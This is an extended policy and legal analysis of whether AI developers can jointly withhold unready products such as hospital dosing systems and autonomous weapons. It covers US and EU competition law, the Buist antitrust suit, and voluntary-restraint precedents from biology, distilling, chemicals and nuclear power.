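Refusal can reduce harm even when another supplier exists, depending on how many customers would switch and how much worse the substitute would be. Suppose ten hospitals want an unready dosing product. The signatories refuse, and three of the hospitals use a downloaded model that causes twice as much harm per hospital. The total harm is the same as if six hospitals had used the signatories' product, rather than all ten. If six hospitals switched, the harm would be equal to that of twelve, and refusing would have made things worse. In general, refusal reduces harm when the share of customers who switch, multiplied by the ratio of the substitute's harm to that of the signatories' product, is less than one.

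This calculation favours joint refusal more in hospitals than in cybercrime. Many hospitals would probably wait, because they answer to regulators and insurers and may need a supplier that will support the product. Criminals have no such reasons to wait and can use any downloaded model that is good enough. Refusing to supply them still makes attacks harder when the best available substitute is much weaker, but that advantage will probably shrink.

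Refusal can also give regulators time to act. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months, although it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A hospital that had built its dosing system around an American model might face a similar delay if the developers withdrew it. During those months, a regulator could issue an emergency rule or finish a standard. If the developers refused before the hospital had built anything, the delay would probably be shorter, because the hospital could start with the downloaded model, but patients would avoid the disruption of a sudden withdrawal.

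For weapons, the effect of an agreement depends on whose army the developers can influence. According to IANS, the committees found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required the use of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A refusal by American developers would not affect that project. It could still keep an unreliable model out of American weapons, where it might kill civilians or the soldiers using it. But a government that sees a rival arming itself may accept more of that risk, so supply from developers outside the agreement strains it more for weapons than for any other use.

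### Conditions that make an agreement more stable

| Condition | How to provide it | Where it is hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can tell a permitted sale from a forbidden one | Name a narrow use case and put the same clause in every contract | Weapons, where a customer may negotiate the meaning of "autonomous" with each company |
| Developers trust one another to refuse | Make the promise take effect only when all the leading developers have signed | Uses that one capable developer already supplies |
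| Restraint is worth something | Keep selling supervised versions, and ask hospitals to favour products that pass | Companies that sell only the withheld product |
| Rivals discover a sale quickly | Let an independent auditor inspect contracts, and require products to list the models inside them | Classified work |
| Defecting brings little gain | Ask insurers and hospitals to require a test result | A single customer that offers one very large contract |
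| A penalty is prompt and matches the contract | Have each developer leave a deposit with a third party, and delay a defector's next test | Contracts worth far more than any deposit |
| The end of the agreement doesn't tempt anyone to sell early | Lift the restriction product by product when each one passes, with no fixed date | Uses for which nobody can design a convincing test |
| A customer cannot easily punish refusal | Refuse together, and rely on the courts where the retaliation is unlawful | Governments, which can lawfully choose another supplier |
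| Outside suppliers attract few customers | Invite new developers to join, and have regulators bind the customer whichever model it uses | Criminals and foreign armed forces |

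## Whether competition law allows a joint declaration

An independent auditor, a deposit and a promise that takes effect only when everyone signs all make an agreement to withhold a product more stable, but they also help a plaintiff prove that competitors made the agreement. American competition law, usually called antitrust law, treats such agreements with great suspicion.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

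Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that separate companies made an agreement and that the agreement was unreasonable.

Courts usually apply the rule of reason to decide whether an agreement is unreasonable, weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. But some kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without hearing why the companies made them. Felstead notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience of an arrangement, or when an industry needs some cooperation to have a product at all, as a sports league does.

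If three developers promised not to supply their products for overnight dosing, a court could treat the promise as a limit on output. It could also treat it as a group boycott, because the developers would be jointly refusing to deal with the dosing firm.

Calling a joint declaration a boycott does not make it automatically illegal. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court wrote that the per se rule for boycotts had generally covered powerful companies that cut off a supplier or customer to stop it from dealing with their competitors. Developers that sell no dosing product of their own would not fit that description.

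The Court ruled against the dentists, who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers that wanted to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers would misread the X-rays and that patients would suffer. The Court applied the rule of reason and rejected this defence because the defence assumed that customers would make dangerous choices if the market gave them what they wanted. Developers who jointly refuse to supply a hospital in order to protect its patients would face the same difficulty.

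The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and losing could be expensive. A private plaintiff that wins normally recovers three times its loss, and each company in the conspiracy is liable for the full amount. If the dosing firm proved it had lost $20 million, it could collect $60 million, plus legal fees, from any one of the developers.

### How a plaintiff would prove an agreement

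One developer can refuse a use without breaching section 1, because an agreement needs at least two parties. Competitors can also make the same choice separately. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that a lawsuit needs facts suggesting an agreement, not just parallel behaviour, to proceed. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore both require human review of medical decisions if each chooses its rule independently.

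But companies can make an illegal agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain's manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose conditions such as minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Court inferred an agreement among them because each had gone along with the plan knowing that it depended on joint action.

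A public declaration with several signatures would be easier to prove than that. According to Felstead, the "real quagmire" is that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection all help to prove an agreement and its terms. If each developer's promise takes effect only when the others sign, the document shows that their decisions depended on one another. The deposit shows what they would lose by competing, and the auditor's reports show who complied.

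### Safety as a defence

The main precedent on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, inferior work that endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was too dangerous for engineering.

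If developers said that competing for dosing contracts would lead somebody to sell a dangerous product, they would be making the engineers' argument. A better argument is that hospitals cannot tell good dosing products from bad ones, and that a shared test helps the makers of good ones win customers. Under the rule of reason, a court can consider that benefit to competition.

But it justifies the test much more easily than the refusal. A court could ask why the developers did not publish the results and let hospitals choose. They might answer that patients suffer from a hospital's bad choice and have no say in it. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable towards a pause in AI development for a similar reason, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. The risk of a dosing error is serious, but it is closer to the risk of a badly designed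 building than to a catastrophe on that scale.

### Biased tests and captured standards

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer had twice failed to get the American Gas Association's seal of approval for its gas burner. It alleged that the tests were not objective and that competing manufacturers influenced them. Gas utilities in the association also refused to supply gas for unapproved burners, so customers could not use them. The lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it, holding that the allegations described a per se violation without deciding whether the burner was safe.

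Courts have since become more willing to apply the rule of reason to standards and certification. Even so, the case shows why developers should not run the dosing test themselves and then agree to refuse every firm whose product fails it.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a private standard that states and cities adopt as law. The association that writes the code was considering whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

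The steel companies had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court still allowed a plastic-conduit maker's damages claim. The Court said that agreeing on a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". It also accepted that safety standards can help competition when they are based on objective expert judgment and set through procedures that prevent bias.

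A dosing standard would therefore be easier to defend if pharmacists and hospitals outnumbered developers on the committee. Setting the pass mark in advance and keeping the test affordable would also help.

### Boycotts with political aims

Developers who refuse to supply autonomous weapons might call their refusal a political protest. *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) concerned about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly represented poor defendants. The city paid them $30 an hour for work in court and $20 for other work. In 1983 they agreed to take no new cases until the fees rose, and the city gave in within about two weeks. The lawyers argued that better pay would mean better representation for the defendants, and that the First Amendment protected their boycott.

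The Supreme Court disagreed and held the lawyers' boycott illegal per se. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), it had protected a 1960s boycott of white merchants by Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, who were demanding equal treatment. The Court distinguished the two cases because the lawyers wanted their customer to pay them more, while the residents were not competitors seeking an advantage in their own market.

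A joint refusal of autonomous weapons would fall between the two. The developers would give up revenue, and if they asked only for a limit on use, they would not be raising their prices. But they would still be competitors withholding a service until a customer accepted their terms. The Court also said that a worthy social aim did not make the lawyers' restraint lawful, so developers would be unwise to rely on the protest argument alone. That argument would be much weaker if they also demanded better payment or protection from liability.

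The government, as the customer, could also prosecute the developers. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal antitrust cases, and it belongs to the same executive branch as the Pentagon. It usually reserves such cases for price fixing, bid rigging and dividing markets, so a prosecution seems unlikely. But the government's treatment of Anthropic in February would still give a company's lawyers reason to worry.

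### The four versions of coordinated pausing

Felstead's analysis of Alaga and Schuett's scheme depends on what the developers promise and to whom. Each version of the promise has a counterpart in the dosing case.

Voluntary pausing raises little concern because it contains no agreement. A joint declaration without a promise is slightly riskier, since the developers have agreed on the words. *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989) is encouraging for them. The academy had called a new eye surgery experimental and urged doctors and patients to be cautious until there was more research. Eight surgeons who performed the operation sued. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for the academy because it had not stopped its members from operating or pressed hospitals and insurers to withhold support. Calling a competitor's product unproven does not restrain trade when everyone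 remains free to sell or buy it.

"Not ready" means nearly the same as "experimental", so developers could probably publish a joint verdict with the evidence for it. But if they all stopped supplying products for that use the next day, a plaintiff would argue that the declaration concealed a promise to stop. Each developer would need records showing that it made the decision itself, for its own reasons.

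An agreement to pause is the legally riskiest form of joint declaration. Felstead warns that it could count as a "naked" restriction on output, one that serves no joint project and only reduces supply. A signed promise to withhold models from overnight dosing would carry the same risk.

**A mutual auditor** is more defensible because each developer contracts only with the auditor. The main legal problem is the promise to stop when another company's model fails, since one company's test result would reduce another's output. Developers could leave that promise out of a dosing agreement, but separate contracts would not remove all the risk. If every developer signed knowing that the plan required the others to sign too, *Interstate Circuit* would help a plaintiff argue that the contracts formed a single agreement among the developers.

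**Pausing requirements** solve the problem, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors.

### Whether a narrow refusal is safer than a pause

A narrow refusal is easier to defend under the rule of reason because developers continue to compete on every other use and can compete to be first to pass the dosing test. The court would also ask whether a less restrictive arrangement could achieve the same benefit. Developers could answer that question better with a carefully limited declaration than with a general pause, especially if the declaration permits supervised trials and lets them release each product as soon as it passes.

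None of this matters if the court applies the per se rule, which has no exception for small markets. A narrow refusal is in one respect more severe than a pause in development, because it cuts the signatories' supply for the refused use to zero, while a pause leaves existing models on sale. A court could treat models for unsupervised dosing as a separate market and find that the agreement had ended competition among its leading suppliers.

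A narrow refusal also exposes the developers to a plaintiff with stronger evidence. Subscribers who complain about a general slowdown have to show how much better their chatbot would otherwise have become. The dosing firm could produce a business plan, letters from interested hospitals and three refusals dated the same day.

So the narrow version is easier to justify, but a victim could find it easier to prove harm. The developers' best chance is probably to persuade the court that their agreement is part of a useful joint project, such as a testing programme, and that the programme would not work without the refusal. They would struggle to show this if hospitals could understand the test results on their own.

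### The waiver request and the lawsuit

These questions reached a court in September 2026. On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower AI development. ABC News reported that he thought it would help if the government mediated talks among the companies, "or at least enable[d]" them. Officials would not have to take part, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver could protect a discussion of whether models are ready for overnight dosing, but it might not protect a promise to withhold them.

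Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. Altman later wrote that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, which makes Grok) in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and they seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

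*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Vanderpool adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the employees' July statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to after *Professional Engineers*.

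They also argue that Amodei's waiver request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's reply shows they intended to go ahead anyway. If courts accept that reasoning, asking for legal permission in public will become risky.

A weakness of the claim is that the four executives could agree that the industry should slow down without agreeing to slow their own companies. The statements set no date, no limit on any model and no penalty. *Twombly* requires facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and the companies can argue that they only expressed similar opinions about policy. The plaintiffs' best response is probably to rely on *Interstate Circuit* and argue that the essay was the invitation and that Lehane's confirmation is evidence the companies acted on it.

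A joint declaration on dosing could supply the details that *Buist* seems to lack, because it would name the use, the companies and the condition for resuming sales. As of early December, eleven weeks after the case began, no ruling had emerged on whether the alleged agreement was illegal.

### What agencies, Congress and experts have offered

For more than two decades, companies could consult federal guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which included "safety zones" where enforcers were unlikely to object. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, calling them outdated. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. He may therefore support new guidance, even though he distrusts calls for an exemption. The agencies have since opened an inquiry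 into replacing the guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work among AI developers.

Congress has also considered an exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier that year. It had not become law when the *Buist* plaintiffs wrote in their complaint that Congress had enacted no exemption.

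Senators were also discussing direct regulation in September. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposed "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. An order to block a model would protect developers that obeyed it from competition claims. A duty of care would protect developers less, because each could comply without agreeing with the others.

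In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would still be useful. They disagreed about what existing law allows. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected to offsetting a loss of competition with safety benefits, since *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids this and the agencies have no expertise in it. The second view matters more for developers who want to withhold a product, because safety is the main benefit they would claim. The Chamber's question covered new capabilities in general, so the answers do not show what the experts would think of a refusal limited to one use.

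### Lawful routes

Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more legal room to work together on safety than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The table ranks seven routes by how well they protect developers from antitrust claims. The last column gives a judgment of how much each would help keep an unready product out of use.

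| Route | Protection | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A law that requires withholding | Almost complete for companies that do what it requires | Very high, but only once it passes |
| 2. Unilateral statements and refusals | Very strong if each decision is independent | Low when a competitor will take the contract |
| 3. A joint petition asking government to act | Very strong for the petition itself | Low at first, high if it succeeds |
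| 4. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Strong while companies follow the approved plan | High if the government agrees, which is unlikely for weapons |
| 5. Published test results | Fairly strong if everyone stays free to buy and sell | Moderate; helps careful customers |
| 6. An independent standards body | Moderate; depends on fair procedures | High if hospitals, insurers or regulators adopt the standard |
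| 7. An agency review letter | Limited; it does not stop private lawsuits | Low alone, but helpful for testing a plan |

The Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from seeking government action together. The Supreme Court held this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), where railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. Even the *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Developers could therefore ask together for a ban on unsupervised dosing until products pass a test. But they could not safely agree to withhold their models until Congress complied, because the Washington lawyers lost their case after using a boycott to pressure a government.

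The Defense Production Act, a less familiar route, lets the government compel production and also approve voluntary agreements among competitors that serve national defence, which the act defines to include emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

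An agreement to keep dangerous cyber tools from unknown customers might qualify. An agreement on overnight dosing would be less likely to qualify, because a faulty hospital product is not usually a matter of national defence. For an agreement on autonomous weapons to qualify, the government would have to approve a refusal to supply its own military.

Joint testing already has some statutory protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to research ventures, and it limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss if the companies notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement. Developers could probably use the act to design and run a dosing test together. But it excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or supply their products, so it would not cover the refusal. Felstead proposes an amendment for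 safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. An amendment limited to single uses could be narrower. The act also protects standards bodies, but not the companies that take part in them.

Before committing themselves, developers could describe the plan to the Justice Department and ask for a review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The letter would not bind the dosing firm or a state attorney general, and the department could later change its position.

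The safest useful plan combines several of these routes. An independent body writes the dosing standard and publishes each product's results. Each developer decides separately whether to supply its product for dosing and states its decision in its own usage policy. The developers then petition together for a law or regulation that makes the standard binding. Before starting, they could request a review letter on the testing programme.

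This plan would work reasonably well where developers are in an assurance game and mostly need to know that selling alone would be a mistake. Published failures and cautious insurers might be enough to convince them. It would work badly in a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer gains by selling no matter what its competitors do, because the plan has no penalty for defection. Developers in that position would need a law or an approved agreement under the Defense Production Act.

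### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph provides an exception. The companies must show that their agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, and that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction must be indispensable to achieving those benefits, and the agreement must not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

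In its *CECED* decision of 1999, the European Commission allowed an agreement among manufacturers responsible for nearly all European sales of washing machines to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. It reasoned that buyers would save on electricity and society would gain from lower pollution. The Commission's willingness to count benefits to society suggests that European regulators might give more weight to patients' safety than an American court would.

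But the washing-machine companies still competed to sell every other model. If no dosing product had yet passed the test, a joint refusal would leave hospitals with nothing to buy from the signatories for unsupervised use. The developers would have to persuade regulators that supervised products were a reasonable substitute, or that the restriction was short enough to preserve real competition to pass the test.

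## What voluntary restraint achieved in other industries

The joint plan that would be easiest for lawyers to defend has no penalty for a developer that breaks it. Other groups have tried restraint with and without penalties. Biologists postponed some of their own experiments, distillers kept their advertisements off television, chemical companies promised to run cleaner and safer plants, and nuclear utilities agreed to inspect one another. In each case a member could gain by doing less than it had promised, though none of these cases exactly matches withholding a product from one use.

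### Biologists who postponed their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, so an altered strain might spread unpredictably.

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

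- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself.

Several of the eleven signatories were leaders in this research, so they were giving up some of their own work. They were less worried about experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria, and asked colleagues only to weigh plans for these carefully. They admitted to acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and said that worthwhile work would have to wait.

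The letter called for the pause to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Berg and colleagues asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. They had not learned much about the hazards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* called evaluating the risks "extremely difficult" and admitted that the scientists knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab. But biologists could now limit the spread of bacteria by building ones that multiply poorly outside a lab, and the participants expected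 this to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

They therefore agreed that most of the work could resume if each laboratory matched its precautions to the estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out and used only bacteria that had passed rigorous tests. They continued to defer a few experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes. AI developers could similarly supply a drug-dosing product to wards where a pharmacist checks each order and keep withholding it from wards without that check.

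A voluntary pause led to a government standard in less than two years, when the NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 for the research it funded. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the conference's containment rules as the model for those guidelines.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested against the pause, but all of them observed it. That is hard to confirm because nobody inspected laboratories. However, biologists had little to gain from a secret breach, since they benefit from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publishing would have revealed the breach. By contrast, an AI developer with a classified weapons contract gets paid without having to tell its rivals anything.

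The pause was also short, and the scientists had no customers pressing them to continue. But most of the people who decided when to resume wanted to do the experiments, a conflict of interest that AI developers would share.

### How one whiskey advertisement ended a 48-year ban

American distillers kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. No federal law required this, as the president of their trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*). Brewers and winemakers were not part of the agreement. The beer industry spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, while distillers spent $227.6 million on all advertising, according to council figures in the Los Angeles Times (1997).

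By then sales of spirits had been falling for about 15 years, and Seagram, one of the largest distillers, was losing patience:

- In autumn 1995 an advertising agency began offering cable channels, including CNN and Comedy Central, a possible campaign for a Seagram vodka, according to the Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads*.
- In March 1996 Seagram showed an advertisement for Crown Royal whiskey on cable. In June it ran one on an NBC station in Corpus Christi, Texas. The Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996) reported its complaint that the ban penalised distillers while beer and wine faced no restrictions.
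- President Bill Clinton urged the industry that month to keep the ban, and Seagram carried on.
- In September no other distiller had yet run an English-language advertisement on television. But in the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*, representatives of two large competitors said they leaned towards ending the ban. One of them wanted "a level playing field".
- On 7 November the council dropped the ban for all its members, as the Minnesota Daily reported.

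The agreement collapsed within eight months of the first cable advertisement. Seagram's rivals easily detected the defection because advertisements are public. But quick detection protects an agreement only if the other companies can punish the defector. The distillers had no fine to impose, and they could not usefully threaten to advertise too, because many of them already wanted to. In terms of the stability condition for repeated dealings, they had little to lose if everyone abandoned restraint.

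Seagram's defection therefore triggered the collapse but was not its only cause. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press adds that a Supreme Court decision partly prompted the council to change its mind. Britain's similar voluntary ban on television advertisements for spirits also ended as a single company prepared to advertise. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the company, United Distillers, was planning a campaign for Bell's whisky.

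Several other distillers, including Allied-Domecq, soon followed Seagram, according to Supermarket News. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that Seagram's advertisements had run in 51 television and 119 radio markets by April 1998.

The national television networks refused liquor advertising for longer. The Federal Communications Commission had no authority over liquor advertising, but it licensed the stations. A sales executive at a station that planned to show Seagram's advertisements told the Los Angeles Times that the commission's interest "could change everything" (*TV Regulators Are Focusing on Liquor Ads by Seagram*). In December 2001, NBC became the first network to accept liquor advertising. It gave up the plan in March 2002 after members of Congress objected, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

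The companies that carried the advertisements were more cautious than the companies that made the whiskey, probably because they had more to fear from the government. Hospitals are in a similar position in the dosing case. They hold licences, and some might keep refusing an unready product even after developers started selling it.

The distillers' ban on television advertising lasted far longer than the average cartel, which survives about five years, but it is unclear whether it did much good. Children who saw no whiskey advertisements on television could still see plenty for beer. The distillers had also never said what evidence would justify ending the ban, so they could end it without showing that anything had become safer.

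### Chemical companies that promised to improve

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to join.

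Members promised to follow six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes specified little about results. One, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox attribute this partly to competition law, which limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

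King and Lenox studied whether such a promise could work without penalties. They could compare members with companies that had promised nothing because American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

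Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill the government required companies to report. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. They measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction, and how that gap changed from year to year.

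Members improved more slowly than non-members. They had also started out dirtier than other companies of their size and type, which fits the suspicion that some joined to improve their image. The association could not keep poor performers out, and members could point to their membership when criticized.

It is less certain than that summary suggests that members improved more slowly. King and Lenox ran a second analysis that controlled for lasting differences between companies. It found no significant difference, though it could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse at the start. King and Lenox concluded only that they had no evidence of a benefit, and that the programme had probably not made members improve faster. Toxic emissions across the industry fell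 by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that had little to do with its promise.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) reported a more damaging result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods meant to separate the effect of membership from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase was equal to almost four years of that decline.

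Membership seems to have prevented accidents. Estimates for the same years range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the statistical method. The difference from the pollution results may be due to who is harmed. An explosion stops production and can kill a company's own workers, so managers have good reason to use safety advice from other members. Pollution mostly harms people outside the plant, while the company pays to reduce it. If the same is true of AI, developers will keep a promise more reliably when the failures it covers would cost them money. A dosing error that leads to a lawsuit is more likely to cost them money than a mistake in a secret military operation.

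### What outside certification added

The association changed the programme after this criticism. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited the research he did with Lenox with directly helping to improve the programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to their findings by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, every member also had to have independent auditors certify that system.

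Researchers have not detected a benefit from adding third-party certification to voluntary programs. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed small benefits, especially for accidents, which are rare.

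*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an earlier working paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), suggests two reasons why certification might have added so little. First, auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. Second, laws and regulations had come to cover most of the activities in the programme's original codes, rising from 13 percent of them in 1988 to 75 percent by 2002.

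Outside audits have looked more useful under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management on which Responsible Care modelled its certification. Two careful studies highlighted in the working paper found that plants certified under ISO 14001 cut their pollution more than other plants did. So an auditor can help, depending on what the auditor checks. For overnight dosing, an auditor who confirmed that a developer had a good process for reviewing medical risks would repeat the weakness of Responsible Care. The auditor should measure how often the product gets a dose dangerously wrong.

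### Nuclear operators who grade one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission said the industry should set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to facing stricter government regulation. That December the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The best-known account is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which is based on well over one hundred interviews. Rees describes the poor state of safety before the accident and credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed. His title refers to the risk that a disaster at the worst plant could turn the public against all the utilities. Gallier (2026) reports in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* that Place, an INPO executive, still makes this argument to companies entering the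 industry.

INPO has put several kinds of pressure on its members, which worked as follows around 2010:

- **Inspection.** About 20 people examined each site every two years and spent two weeks there. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors. The others came on loan from the industry, some of them only for that inspection, and those visitors could not work for the utility under review.
- **Ranking.** INPO graded every site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
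- **Insurance.** The industry's mutual insurer looked at the grades and charged better plants less. It also required utilities to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight. None had ever left.
- **Referral to the regulator.** INPO kept its grades from the public but told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems at particular plants. The NRC can order a plant to shut down.

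These pressures combined at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From late 1984 INPO's inspectors reported widespread problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The utility's response did not satisfy them, so they inspected again and wrote to its managers. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the utility submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO called it seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO could not close the plant itself, but its technical judgment made it much harder for the utility to argue with the regulator.

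A large industry can afford this system. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. With that budget, INPO could pay its inspectors about as well as the utilities paid their own staff. A similar pay rule would be expensive but useful for anyone testing AI.

Emergency shutdowns became much less frequent over three decades, but it is hard to say how much of that improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. The NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. INPO probably helped, since Rees's interviews and the events at Peach Bottom show how it changed managers' behavior, but the evidence for its success is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce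 pollution.

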